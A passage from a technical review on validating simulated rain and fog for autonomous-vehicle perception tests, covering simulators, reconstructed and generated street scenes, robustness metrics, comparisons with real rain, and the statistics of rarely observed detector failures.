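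CARLA's built-in weather simulates more of rain's effects. Its precipitation setting adds falling rain, puddles and droplets on the camera, but its scale of 0 to 100% has no fixed relation to mm/h. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used this weather system for a much larger experiment, reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a virtual car towards a stop sign at 48 km/h and averaged the confidence of five detectors. The detectors passed if this average reached 0.75 while the car was still at least 25.55 metres away, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road.

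The first round of simulations varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles over three levels each. Every combination of these was tested with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog and a low sun degraded the detector's performance the most. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

Because the scenarios share a design, a reader can separate some of the causes. In one daytime run without rain, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, and the average confidence stayed below 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres away. With the same ambulance, precipitation at 67% and some cloud, the average confidence stayed below 0.75 until 11 or 12 metres. Rain and cloud together shortened the warning distance by about 2 metres, and the ambulance shortened it by at least 12. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the second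 failure to the rain and the ambulance combined, but the ambulance alone was enough to cause a failure.

In a rainy night run, the detector's confidence rose to 0.68 at about 16.5 metres from the sign, dropped to 0.55 at 13.5 metres, and passed 0.75 a metre later. A test that records only whether the detector eventually detects the sign, or that measures confidence at a single distance, would miss this drop. A vehicle that begins to brake and then stops detecting the sign may release the brakes again.

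The test is too lenient on wet roads because Vassilev and colleagues applied the dry-road stopping distance to every scenario, including the ones with puddles. They calculate that on a wet road with low but plausible grip, the car would need 50.7 metres to stop. Some of the rainy runs that passed might fail if the required distance changed with the weather.

### Streets rebuilt from driving logs

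Artists have to build every object in a CARLA scene, and real surfaces are hard to imitate. Since 2019, many researchers have turned to scenes that software reconstructs from driving logs, the sensor recordings from a test car's ordinary trips. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. An optimisation program adjusts these values until pictures computed from the ellipsoids match the recorded ones. The software can then compute the view from positions that the camera never occupied.

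This allows closed-loop testing on a real street, which is not possible with photographs that have rain added. In a closed-loop test, the driving system's decisions determine what its cameras see next. If rain makes the system brake late, the car gets closer to the one in front, and the next image shows the shorter distance.

The simplest way to add weather to such a scene is with a text prompt. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) reports editing reconstructed nuScenes streets with prompts such as "make it rain". The prompt doesn't specify a rain rate, so a tester can look for failures in the resulting scene but can't relate them to a rain rate.

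In *GSRAIN*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) tried to simulate rain at a realistic scale, using drop sizes and speeds measured in real rain. They name two earlier methods, RainyGS and WeatherEdit, that also represent rain or its effects with ellipsoids but don't use such measurements. GSRAIN models the drops separately from the general look of a wet day.

Wang and colleagues modelled the drops with curves fitted to measurements of real rain. At a rainfall rate of 8.5 mm/h, the software puts 1,190 drops in each cubic metre, with an average diameter of about 0.8 mm. It fills a 6-metre-wide cube around the camera with about 257,000 drops and draws each as a short chain of ellipsoids along its path. Beyond the cube, it adds large, faint ellipsoids as haze.

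Readers can check these settings by calculating how much water falls from the number, size and speed of the drops. The published values for nominal rates of 1.2, 8.5 and 12 mm/h give about 0.8, 6.6 and 11 mm/h. The fitted curves probably contain too few of the rare large drops, which carry a lot of the water, and the speeds they assume are also somewhat low. The error is no worse than that of a typical sprinkler setting, but it means that the simulator's "8.5 mm/h" is only approximate, even though it comes from measured rain.

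The appearance of the drops also depends on the camera's exposure time. A drop falling at 4 m/s leaves a streak 20 cm long in the 0.05-second exposure that Wang and colleagues used. In the 2-millisecond exposure that Halder and colleagues assumed for KITTI, the same drop falls only 8 mm and leaves a shorter, more distinct streak. If a test uses the wrong exposure time, the simulated images contain streaks that the detector's own camera would not record.

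The wet look comes from a neural network that turns dry images into rainy ones. Wang and colleagues collected 161 clear and 161 rainy images, trained the network on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. They then applied it to the recorded views and rebuilt the scene from the results. The rebuilt scene has the wet, reflective road that the 2019 rendering lacked. But the network doesn't take the rain rate as an input, so the road appears equally wet at 1.2 and 12 mm/h, even though the streaks and haze increase. The method also only covers rates up to 13 mm/h, far below those used on the sprinkler tracks.

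Wang and colleagues ran two small detectors on two reconstructed crossings. For a light-coloured car near the camera, detection confidence stayed at about 0.85 at every rain rate. For a darker car farther away, it fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 in dry weather to about 0.4, and at 12 mm/h one detector classified the car as a truck. Because the same rain affected the two cars so differently, a test needs a realistic range of objects and distances even if the rain is simulated perfectly.

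They also tested UniAD, a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path, in a closed loop. When another car cut in 10 metres ahead, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain at 1.2 mm/h, but crashed at 8.5 and 12 mm/h. These results don't show that the performance limit lies between 1.2 and 8.5 mm/h, because even in clear weather the two cars were at one point 0.11 seconds from colliding, and almost any disturbance could have turned that into a crash. In a second scenario, with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, UniAD never crashed, and its closest approach came at 8.5 mm/h, not at 12. One reported run for each rain rate is too few to locate a limit in either scenario.

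### Streets generated by a model

Reconstruction works best close to the route the recording car drove. The driverless taxi operator Waymo claims that scenes made with Gaussian splatting break down visually when the simulated car leaves that route, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo has therefore moved to a model that generates the whole scene.

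Waymo (2026) describes this system, the Waymo World Model, as an adaptation of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images, along with lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors. The tester can describe the weather and time of day in text, change the road layout or the behaviour of other traffic, or start from an ordinary dashcam video. One of Waymo's examples is a drive across the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow.

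Waymo built the model to test situations that its cars have never recorded. This is useful for finding unknown failures, but less so for estimating a failure rate. The process does not need a formula for drops or attenuation, so the generated rain reflects whatever the model learned from videos of rain. A description such as "heavy rain" also does not specify the rain rate. And if Waymo's cars have never encountered a situation, there is no recording to compare with the generated version.

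A model that adds weather to an image can also change other parts of the scene. Wang and colleagues gave a commercial image model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, three views of the same street from neighbouring cameras and asked it to add rain but preserve the content. The model added an umbrella to a pedestrian in the left view only. An umbrella is plausible in rain, but it should appear in every view that shows the pedestrian. If a detector then misses that person, the tester cannot tell whether the rain, the umbrella or the inconsistency between views caused the miss. Gemini is a general image editor, and Waymo's model may well be more consistent.

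### Searching for the first failure

Once a tester can turn the rain up and down, an obvious experiment is to increase it until the detector fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, built a measure on this idea. They add computed weather to a clear image at intensity *i*, which runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for the strongest effect the software offers. They raise *i* in steps of 0.025 until the detector's output differs from its output on the clear image. A difference means that the reported class has changed, or that the new box no longer overlaps the old one sufficiently. The first intensity at which this happens is the image's first-failure coefficient, and the detector's score is the average over all images:

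score = (1/n) × Σ (first-failure coefficient of image *x*)

If three images first fail at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.75, the score is 0.45.

Pettersen and Zhu try every step in order. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range, would need far fewer images, but it works only if a detector that has failed keeps failing as the weather gets worse. They consider this unproven, and the irregular scores that Halder and colleagues found in rain are a good reason for caution.

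Four detectors were tested on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from the COCO collection, under fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. The table gives some of the scores. The "spread" column gives the standard deviation across images in rain.

| Detector | Rain | Spread | Fog | Brightening | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
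| YOLOv11s | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Detectron2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Faster R-CNN scores 71.9% overall, against about 43% for the two YOLO models. But more than a third of that lead comes from brightening alone, which did not change Faster R-CNN's output on any image. The relevant comparison for rain is 0.62 against 0.40.

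Neither average is a safe limit. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on above 70% fog, the average level at which it fails, but roughly half the images have already failed by then. In rain, if the coefficients follow a bell curve, Faster R-CNN has failed on about one image in six at an intensity of 0.42. On the same assumption, a tester who tolerates a 1% miss rate would have to set the limit near 0.15, not at the average of 0.62. Pettersen and Zhu say that the choice of a limit may have to account for the standard deviation.

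The intensity scale is also a problem because no one has established what 0.62 means in mm/h and the steps are uneven. In rain, the confidence of all four detectors dropped suddenly at intensities of about 0.4 and 0.6. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these drops to the weather software rather than the detectors. Three of the four scores for rain lie within 0.01 of the first drop, and Faster R-CNN's lies just above the second. Individual images vary too much for every failure to occur at one of these drops, but the scores may largely reflect where the software abruptly makes its rain heavier. Software with smoother steps could give different scores and perhaps a different ranking. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that the scale needs calibration against measured rain before the thresholds can be used in practice.

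The measure also uses the clear-weather output as its reference, even if that output is wrong. YOLOv10n, one of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, classified a nearby truck as a car in dry weather, and its confidence in this mistake rose as the rain increased. The classification never changed, so the detector would get a perfect score of 1 on that object. If the rain had led it to classify the truck correctly, Pettersen and Zhu's method would have recorded a failure. A pedestrian whom the detector misses in clear weather also cannot count against it.

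The method also uses only the best-recognised object in each image. This will often be something large and close, so the detector could miss a distant pedestrian in the lightest drizzle without affecting the score. Conversely, if rain makes the detector slightly more confident about a second car than about the first, the best-recognised object changes, and the method counts a failure although the detector still reports both cars. Comparing the output with hand-made labels for every object would fix all of these problems. This requires labelling the images, but KITTI and similar datasets already have such labels.

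Pettersen and Zhu also used the score to measure the effect of training. A student racing team in Oxford had trained a traffic-cone detector on simulated versions of the same seven conditions. Its overall score rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further training did not help. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original. A detector trained on simulated rain may have learned only to handle the way the software draws rain.

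Halder and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing their retrained detector on real rain. After they trained Faster R-CNN on their computed rain, its average precision on 1,000 rainy nuScenes images rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. The original detector had scored 19.5% on clear images, so the training closed about a sixth of the gap between clear and rainy scenes. Differences between the streets in the two sets of images may explain some of the remaining gap, as may the wet roads and wet glass that the computed rain lacked.

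## Checking simulated rain against real rain

A tester can compare simulated rain with real rain using four increasingly strict checks, and a simulator can pass one but fail a stricter one. The first is whether the simulated data look like real data. The second is whether statistics of the sensor's output match, such as how many laser points return from a target. The third is whether the detector's average score is similar in simulated and real rain. The fourth is whether the detector fails on the same individual cases in both.

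### Data that look alike

Early checks were often visual. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) presents a lidar weather simulator and shows a street in simulated rain of 35 mm/h beside a different street in real rain. Both scenes have fewer points and shorter visibility than a dry one. This comparison would reveal a large error in the simulated rain but not a moderate one, because two streets return different numbers of points even in dry weather.

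In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to rate rainy street images from 1 to 5. Some images came from their program CascadeRS, which adds streaks, fog, reflections and puddles to clear photographs. Real rain got the top mark in 38.8% of ratings and CascadeRS in 19.3%. But people are not very reliable judges of this, since about one rating in seven gave real rain one of the two lowest marks.

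The group also used a common automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the measure is the distance between the distributions of these numbers in two collections, so a lower distance means the collections are more alike. Compared with ACDC, a collection of real driving images in bad weather, CascadeRS had its lowest distance, 99, at intensity 10 on its scale of 0 to 100, and its highest, 165, at intensity 100. The unaltered clear photographs scored 118, so by this measure they were closer to real rain than the simulated rain of Halder and colleagues, which scored 147 at 40 mm/h. Tijink and colleagues suggest that the real collections contain few images of extreme rain, which would raise the distance for any simulator that produces it.

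Research on fog shows more clearly that synthetic weather can look realistic and still be poor training data. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, showed people pairs of images, and in 93% of 440 judgements they preferred the new synthetic fog to that of an established method. But detectors trained on this fog and then on real fog in the standard way did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. Raising the learning rate tenfold for the real fog, which lets the real images change the network more, made them better than those detectors by up to 0.0117 in average precision. The synthetic fog evidently contained something that misled the detectors, and a flaw that distorts training could also distort testing.

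### Sensor statistics that match

A lidar simulator can be inaccurate even without rain. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compares how many points a real lidar and a simulated one return from objects at each distance, and summarizes the difference in one score. Of three lidar set-ups in the CARLA simulator, the one with unevenly spaced beams matched the real sensor better than those with even spacing. If a simulated lidar returns twice as many points as the real one from a distant pedestrian in dry weather, it will still return too many after simulated rain removes a quarter of them.

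Xia and colleagues made a similar comparison for sprinkler rain. They used the same model of lidar, and the same kind of dummy 20 metres away, as an earlier set of 728 recordings in natural rain. For each path through the sprinkler field, they compared the number of points on the dummy and the points' average reflectivity with the range observed in natural rain of the same rate. If natural rain gives values between *L* and *U* and the sprinklers give *y*, the deviation is

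D = max(0, L − y, y − U) / (U − L)

So if natural rain returns 400 to 500 points and the sprinklers return 550, *D* is 0.5. A value inside the range gives 0.

At a single setting, nominally drizzle, the simulated rain was equivalent to natural rain of 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, depending on the path. Realistic drops did not guarantee a realistic sensor response. On the path with the most realistic mix of drop sizes and speeds, the lidar returned clearly more points than it does in natural rain, so the simulated rain interfered with it too little. The two paths with the heaviest rain had the least realistic drops, and their lidar readings were near or below the bottom of the natural range.

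A simulation can also match one statistic and get others wrong. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares two physical models of how fog affects a lidar pulse. In strong fog, both models give the same attenuation, 0.029 per metre, but they give different values for backscatter, the light that fog returns to the sensor. One model divides 0.046 by the visibility in metres and gets about 0.0011. The other adds up the scattering from droplets of every size and gets 0.0202, about 18 times as much. In moderate fog the ratio is about 23.

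These exact ratios are doubtful. Shinde and colleagues assumed a visibility of 40 metres, but at an attenuation of 0.029 per metre, 31% of the light remains after that distance. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which only 5% remains. But correcting the visibility would make the disagreement larger. A tester who measured only how much fog weakens a target's echo could approve either model, although the two models predict very different numbers of false echoes.

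### Average scores that match

The loosest check on a detector's score is whether it moves in the right direction. Wang and colleagues argue that their simulated rain is realistic because detection confidence falls as the rain gets heavier, as they expect it to in real rain. But almost any damage to an image lowers confidence, so the direction of the change does not show that its size is right.

Tijink and colleagues compared the average precision of a detector called DINO Teacher on clear images, real rain from ACDC and simulated rain. The table gives the results in per cent, with CascadeRS at its highest setting.

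| Objects | Clear images | Real rain | CascadeRS at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Small in the image | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 31.0 | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| Large | 57.3 | 41.7 | 46.8 |

The overall scores in real and simulated rain nearly agree, but the simulated rain lowers scores too much for small objects and too little for large ones. Simulation therefore overestimates performance on the objects that are usually nearest the car. The overall scores agree at the intensity setting where the images looked least like real rain, so a tester who chose the intensity by appearance would have picked a setting almost at the opposite end of the scale.

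Even the overall agreement may be a coincidence. The real and simulated images show different streets, and ACDC has many images with drops on the lens, which CascadeRS does not simulate. Some of the decline from 32.2 to 19.1 may have causes other than falling rain and wet roads. If so, the model would score above 19.1 on images from a simulator that reproduced falling rain and wet roads perfectly.

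### The Tongji comparison

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared six sources of artificial rain with natural rain in *A Comparative Study on the Machine Vision Realism of Rainfall Simulation Methods*. The group, based at Tongji University in Shanghai, tested two sprinkler sites, three commercial or research simulators labelled A, B and C, and a generative model that turns dry images into rainy ones.

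The benchmark was 1,950 real images in dry weather and in light, moderate and heavy rain. For image quality, the group measured sharpness by adding up the squared differences in brightness between pixels two apart. Rain blurs edges and lowers this sum, and the damage ratio is the share of sharpness lost:

damage ratio = (average sharpness of clear images − sharpness of rainy image) / average sharpness of clear images

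To test detection, the group placed a pedestrian 20 metres from the camera and recorded how often YOLOv8, a widely used detector, missed the pedestrian and how its confidence changed.

In real rain, the middle half of the damage ratios ran from 25% to 54% in light rain, 45% to 71% in moderate rain and 41% to 73% in heavy rain. Damage rose significantly from light rain to moderate or heavy rain, but not from moderate to heavy. Average confidence changed by only +0.009 in light rain, −0.026 in moderate rain and +0.014 in heavy rain. The differences between rain levels were not statistically significant, which casts some doubt on the falling trend that Wang and colleagues expected.

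An artificial source passed at a rain level if its average fell within the middle half of the real values. The table shows how often each source passed and the overall mark Chen and colleagues gave it.

| Source | Damage in range, of 3 levels | Damage rises as in real rain, of 2 comparisons | Confidence in range, of 3 levels | Overall mark, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
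| Simulator B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sprinkler site B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulator C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Generative model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sprinkler site A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The group ranks simulator A first, followed by simulator B and sprinkler site B. By type, it ranks computer simulation first, sprinklers second and the generative model last. The ranking by type depends heavily on simulator A, because the other two simulators got the same mark as the better sprinkler site and the generative model.

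Simulator A's lead may also be partly due to the chosen settings. "Heavy rain" meant a rain setting of 50% in simulator A, 90% in B and 100% in C, and the group tried only one setting for each level. Simulator C degraded the images too much at every level, so it might have done better at lower settings. The group lists this as a limitation.

No source matched the confidence change in moderate rain, but the benchmark there comes from only seven scenes. The benchmark's range, −0.067 to −0.003, is below zero, while the ranges for lighter and heavier rain include zero. This difference is more likely due to the particular scenes than to the rain.

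The larger problem is that the rain was too light to test a performance limit. The group's "heavy" class starts at 4 mm/h. YOLOv8 never missed the pedestrian in real rain or in any of the six artificial kinds, so every miss rate was zero. A simulator with no rain would have given the same result. The comparison gives some information about image damage in ordinary wet weather, but it doesn't show which kind of artificial rain would give the right miss rate in a downpour.

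### Failures that match case by case

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios in the field and rebuilds each one in a simulator. The results of this paired test fit in a small table.

| | Missed in simulation | Detected in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed in the field** | 0 | 10 |
| **Detected in the field** | 10 | 80 |

The miss rate is 10% both in the field and in simulation. The two give the same result in 80 of the 100 scenarios, but no scenario is missed in both. If the simulator's misses were unrelated to the real ones, the tester would expect about one shared miss, and would see none about a third of the time. A useful simulator might reproduce eight of the ten real misses.

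A simulator that matches the real average miss rate but produces different failures is dangerous to rely on when conditions change. Suppose a detector misses ten of 100 people both in the field and in simulation, but those missed in the field carried umbrellas and those missed in simulation wore dark coats. If umbrellas become twice as common, the real miss rate rises towards 20%, while the simulated rate stays at 10%. The simulation results would also lead the developer to work on detecting people in dark coats instead of people with umbrellas. A constant gap between the two miss rates would do less harm, since an engineer can correct for it numerically.

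A fair paired test needs real and simulated images with the same content. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore compares an algorithm's performance only on images with equivalent content. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) pairs each real object with its simulated counterpart and compares how well the algorithm does on the two. Its demonstration uses rocks on lunar terrain, which are much easier to reproduce than a pedestrian crossing a street in a storm because they stay still and dry.

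Sprinklers make it easier to pair real recordings with simulated ones. *REHEARSE-3D* provides lidar recordings made under sprinklers set to 10, 25 and 50 mm/h, along with simulated versions made by applying a lidar rain model to dry recordings at the same three rates. But the calibration that Xia and colleagues cite for this facility found only about 31 mm/h at the 50 mm/h setting. If the sprinklers delivered the same amount during these recordings, then, assuming Marshall–Palmer drop sizes, the real lidar would lose about 27% of its signal from a target at 50 metres and the simulated one about 35%, so even a perfect simulator would appear to overstate the effect of rain.

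Paired tests also need repeated field runs, because near a detector's limit the same pedestrian in the same rain may be missed on one run and detected on the next. If the chance of a miss is one half, two real runs agree only half the time, and no simulator can be expected to match a real run more often than that. The rain comparisons described here pair rain rates and targets, but none pairs individual misses.

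### Tuning on the data used for checking

Agreement between simulated and real scores means less if somebody adjusted the simulator to produce it. CascadeRS makes this easy, because the detector's overall score falls in small steps from 30.8 to 19.9 across the program's ten intensity settings. Any real score between those two values would lie within about 0.8 points of the score at one of the settings. A tester who picks the best setting and reports a close match has shown only that the real score falls within the simulator's range. Tijink and colleagues did not tune the program in this way, but anyone who adopts setting 100 because of its score would be doing so. The scores for small, medium and large objects are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice, and they don't match the real scores.

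Tuning can also happen inside the model. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) centres the simulated lidar intensity of spray droplets on 0.0025, because the intensities in Waymo's public driving recordings were mostly between 0.002 and 0.003. This is a sensible use of real data, but comparing the simulated intensities with the same recordings afterwards could reveal little except a programming mistake. The same applies to Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog, which takes its brightness limits from more than 2,000 real fog images.

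The remedy is to keep some real data out of the tuning. The tester should hold back whole storms, and preferably a whole site, because neighbouring video frames are too similar for a random selection of frames to be enough. Where data are too scarce for that, the tester should claim less. Xia and colleagues used the lidar readings from natural rain to widen the uncertainty of unrealistic sprinkler paths, and did not present those readings as independent validation, "to avoid circular reasoning".

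### Rain beyond the field data

A tester can check a simulator only against field data, but needs the simulator most for conditions where field data are missing. Both collections of natural rain that Xia and colleagues used stop at 20 mm/h, although one covers a full year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. Field data can also be missing for a particular task. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) tests cars that share their sensor data in bad weather. It uses simulated rain, snow and fog because no real recordings of such sharing existed, so there was also nothing to check the results against.

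Engineers have a case for trusting a physics-based simulator beyond its data because the attenuation law has the same form at 100 mm/h as at 20 mm/h. They can also check the parts of the law separately. A weather station can count the drops in a violent storm without a car present, and a laboratory can measure how a single drop scatters light. A generative model that learned rain from videos has no such parts to check, so its behaviour in rain outside its training data is much harder to defend.

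However, a simulator can use a correct physical law and still be incomplete. Attenuation along the path could not explain the lidar signals at Cardington, and it leaves out the water on the glass that caused failures in AAA's tests. That water need not increase in proportion to the rain rate, since a wiper may clear the glass well enough up to some rate but not beyond it. The two fog models that Shinde and colleagues compared are both based on recognised physics, yet they give widely different results for backscatter. Physics also describes only the data that reach the detector, not how a neural network will respond to them, and that response may be as irregular as the one Halder and colleagues found.

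The evidence supports extrapolating signal loss much better than extrapolating a miss rate. A direct test would be to tune a simulator on rain below 10 mm/h, record its predictions for 20 mm/h, and then compare them with field data. A wrong prediction would count heavily against using the simulator at 100 mm/h. A correct one would give some support for using it there, but would cover only one doubling of the rain rate, and 100 mm/h is more than two doublings above 20 mm/h.

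Rain halls can extend the range of rain rates available for testing. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes one in Tsukuba, Japan, that produces between 15 and 300 mm/h. Researchers recorded a car's lidar there in rain of 15, 30 and 50 mm/h, with an instrument nearby to measure the drops. For a fair comparison, the simulator has to use the drop sizes and speeds measured in the hall, not those of natural rain. Such a test can show whether a simulated lidar responds correctly to known drops at 200 mm/h, but not whether drops in a natural storm of 200 mm/h have the same sizes and speeds.

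## The statistics of failures that are rarely seen

Only field data can check a simulator, but a detector good enough to deploy rarely fails in the field. After a winter of driving in the rain, a tester may have recorded two missed pedestrians, or none. Such a record limits how high the true miss rate can be, but that limit is often much higher than the observed rate.

### When no failure occurs

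Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it detects *n* pedestrians in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high miss rate makes such a run unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the detector misses nobody in 300 encounters, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. After 20 encounters without a miss, the exact limit is 14%, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in seven could still have that record. Establishing the same limit with greater confidence takes more encounters. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the general form of the limit, −ln(α)/n, in which the numerator rises from 3 at 95% confidence to about 9 at 99.99%.

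The 95% means that if the miss rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains. It is not the probability that the miss rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, an estimate of how plausible each rate was before the test.

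ISO 21448 uses the same formula to calculate how far a test fleet must drive. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard does not require a particular confidence level, and that its example uses only 67%. At that level the numerator is 1.1 instead of 3, so a manufacturer could reduce its test distance by almost two thirds without improving the car.

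Good detectors can also fail the test. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a detector has to complete 30,000 encounters without a miss. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of doing so. Even at 1 in 100,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When a few failures occur

If the detector misses *k* of *n* pedestrians, the exact upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer misses is 5%:

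Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* encounters out of *n*. For small miss rates, the solution is again a constant divided by *n*.

| Misses | 95% upper limit | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |
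| 10 | 17.0 / n | 170,000 |

The two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves 2.5% on each side. The test car described at the start missed 6 of 20 pedestrians in heavy rain and 10 of 980 in dry weather. The interval runs from 12% to 54% for rain and from about 0.5% to 1.9% for dry weather. The tester can be confident that rain makes the detector worse, but can't tell whether it then misses one pedestrian in eight or one in two. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors doesn't work with so few failures. After a test with no misses, it gives an interval of zero width.

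The tester has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. Suppose the tester plans for 30,000 encounters with no misses, sees one miss, then extends the test to 47,000 encounters and passes the detector under the second row. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing under either row alone. If the tester accepts a pass under either row, the chance rises to about 7.6%, and it rises further with every extension. In the ISO-based test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, one failure therefore ends the test. The manufacturer may have to modify the system, and the count starts again from zero.

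An alternative is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester decide after every failure whether to stop. This can avoid restarts, but it does little to shorten the minimum test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it can be shorter than the zero-failure test only if the tester accepts that a system meeting a target stricter than the requirement will fail the test about 92% of the time or more.

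### From encounters to driving hours

As an invented example, suppose it rains heavily during 0.5% of driving hours and a car has two relevant encounters with pedestrians per hour. The car then averages 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 encounters in heavy rain per hour of driving, so collecting 30,000 of them would take 3 million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about three and a half years.

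Testers can shorten the trial by sending cars wherever storms are forecast. If this raises the share of heavy rain from 0.5% to 5% of driving hours, they need only 300,000 hours. The measured miss rate in heavy rain needs no correction for this oversampling, provided that the storms resemble those in which the detector will be used. A rate measured in coastal drizzle would not be right for mountain showers, which have different raindrops.

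Nor does the test fleet have to measure how often heavy rain occurs. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method from ISO 21448 that splits the rate of a hazard into two factors:

hazards per hour = triggering conditions per hour × probability of a hazard in each

Decades of weather records can help estimate the first factor, and the test fleet estimates the second. In the example, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.01 encounters per hour give one missed pedestrian in heavy rain per million hours. Both estimates are uncertain, and their chances of error add up. To keep 95% confidence in the product, the tester could allow each factor a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the number of encounters required from 30,000 to about 37,000.

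### Why the true need is larger

The calculation so far treats encounters as independent, but encounters in one storm share the same drops, wind and light. If a detector has trouble with one pedestrian, it will probably have trouble with the next. The within-storm correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that encounters in one storm are no more alike than encounters in different storms, and 1 means that they all turn out the same way. With *m* encounters per storm and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of encounters shrinks by the factor

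1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 encounters per storm and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to only about 5,000 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 6 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent encounters would give.

Even a small within-storm correlation, such as 0.05, can come from a detector that fails only in rare conditions. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in one storm in 500, which has some unusual mixture of drops and light, and misses none in the other 499. The average miss rate is 1 in 10,000 and the within-storm correlation is 0.05. To rule out such a detector, the tester has to encounter one of the bad storms, which takes about 1,500 storms for 95% confidence. At 100 encounters per storm, that is 150,000 encounters, or 15 million hours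 at the original rate. The shrinkage formula gives about 18 million hours, but it is only a rule of thumb for a test without failures because it describes the variance of an estimated rate.

The tester also can't measure the correlation from a test without misses, because such a test doesn't show whether misses come in groups. The tester has to take the value from an earlier detector or assume one.

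Video frames are even more closely related than encounters. If a pedestrian is visible for three seconds at 30 frames per second, one encounter produces 90 frames. A tester who counts 30,000 frames as 30,000 trials has only about 333 encounters, so the true limit is 0.9%, not 0.01%. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement can go ahead, and they count each decision, rather than each camera sample, as one trial. They also accept that successive decisions influence one another, so independence is "only approximate, at best".

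Some misses never enter the record. As Taylor and colleagues pointed out, a miss leaves no trace while the vehicle is driving. If reviewers find only half of the misses, finding none in n encounters limits the true rate to 6/n instead of 3/n. Counting only crashes and emergency stops weakens the limit further. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which models highway driving, estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can turn into failures of the whole vehicle. At that rate, 30,000 encounters without a vehicle failure limit the miss rate to about 1 in 2,000. The model assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold in practice.

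Records can also omit the type of each failure. Four failures logged in 50,000 decisions may be four misses, four false alarms or a mixture. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Even a detailed log leaves some outcomes uncertain. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The assessor has to reconstruct it, usually by simulation, so field evidence can also depend on a simulator. Salako and Muhammad treat the reconstructed outcomes as correct and say that their method does not include the uncertainty in them.

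### After a software update

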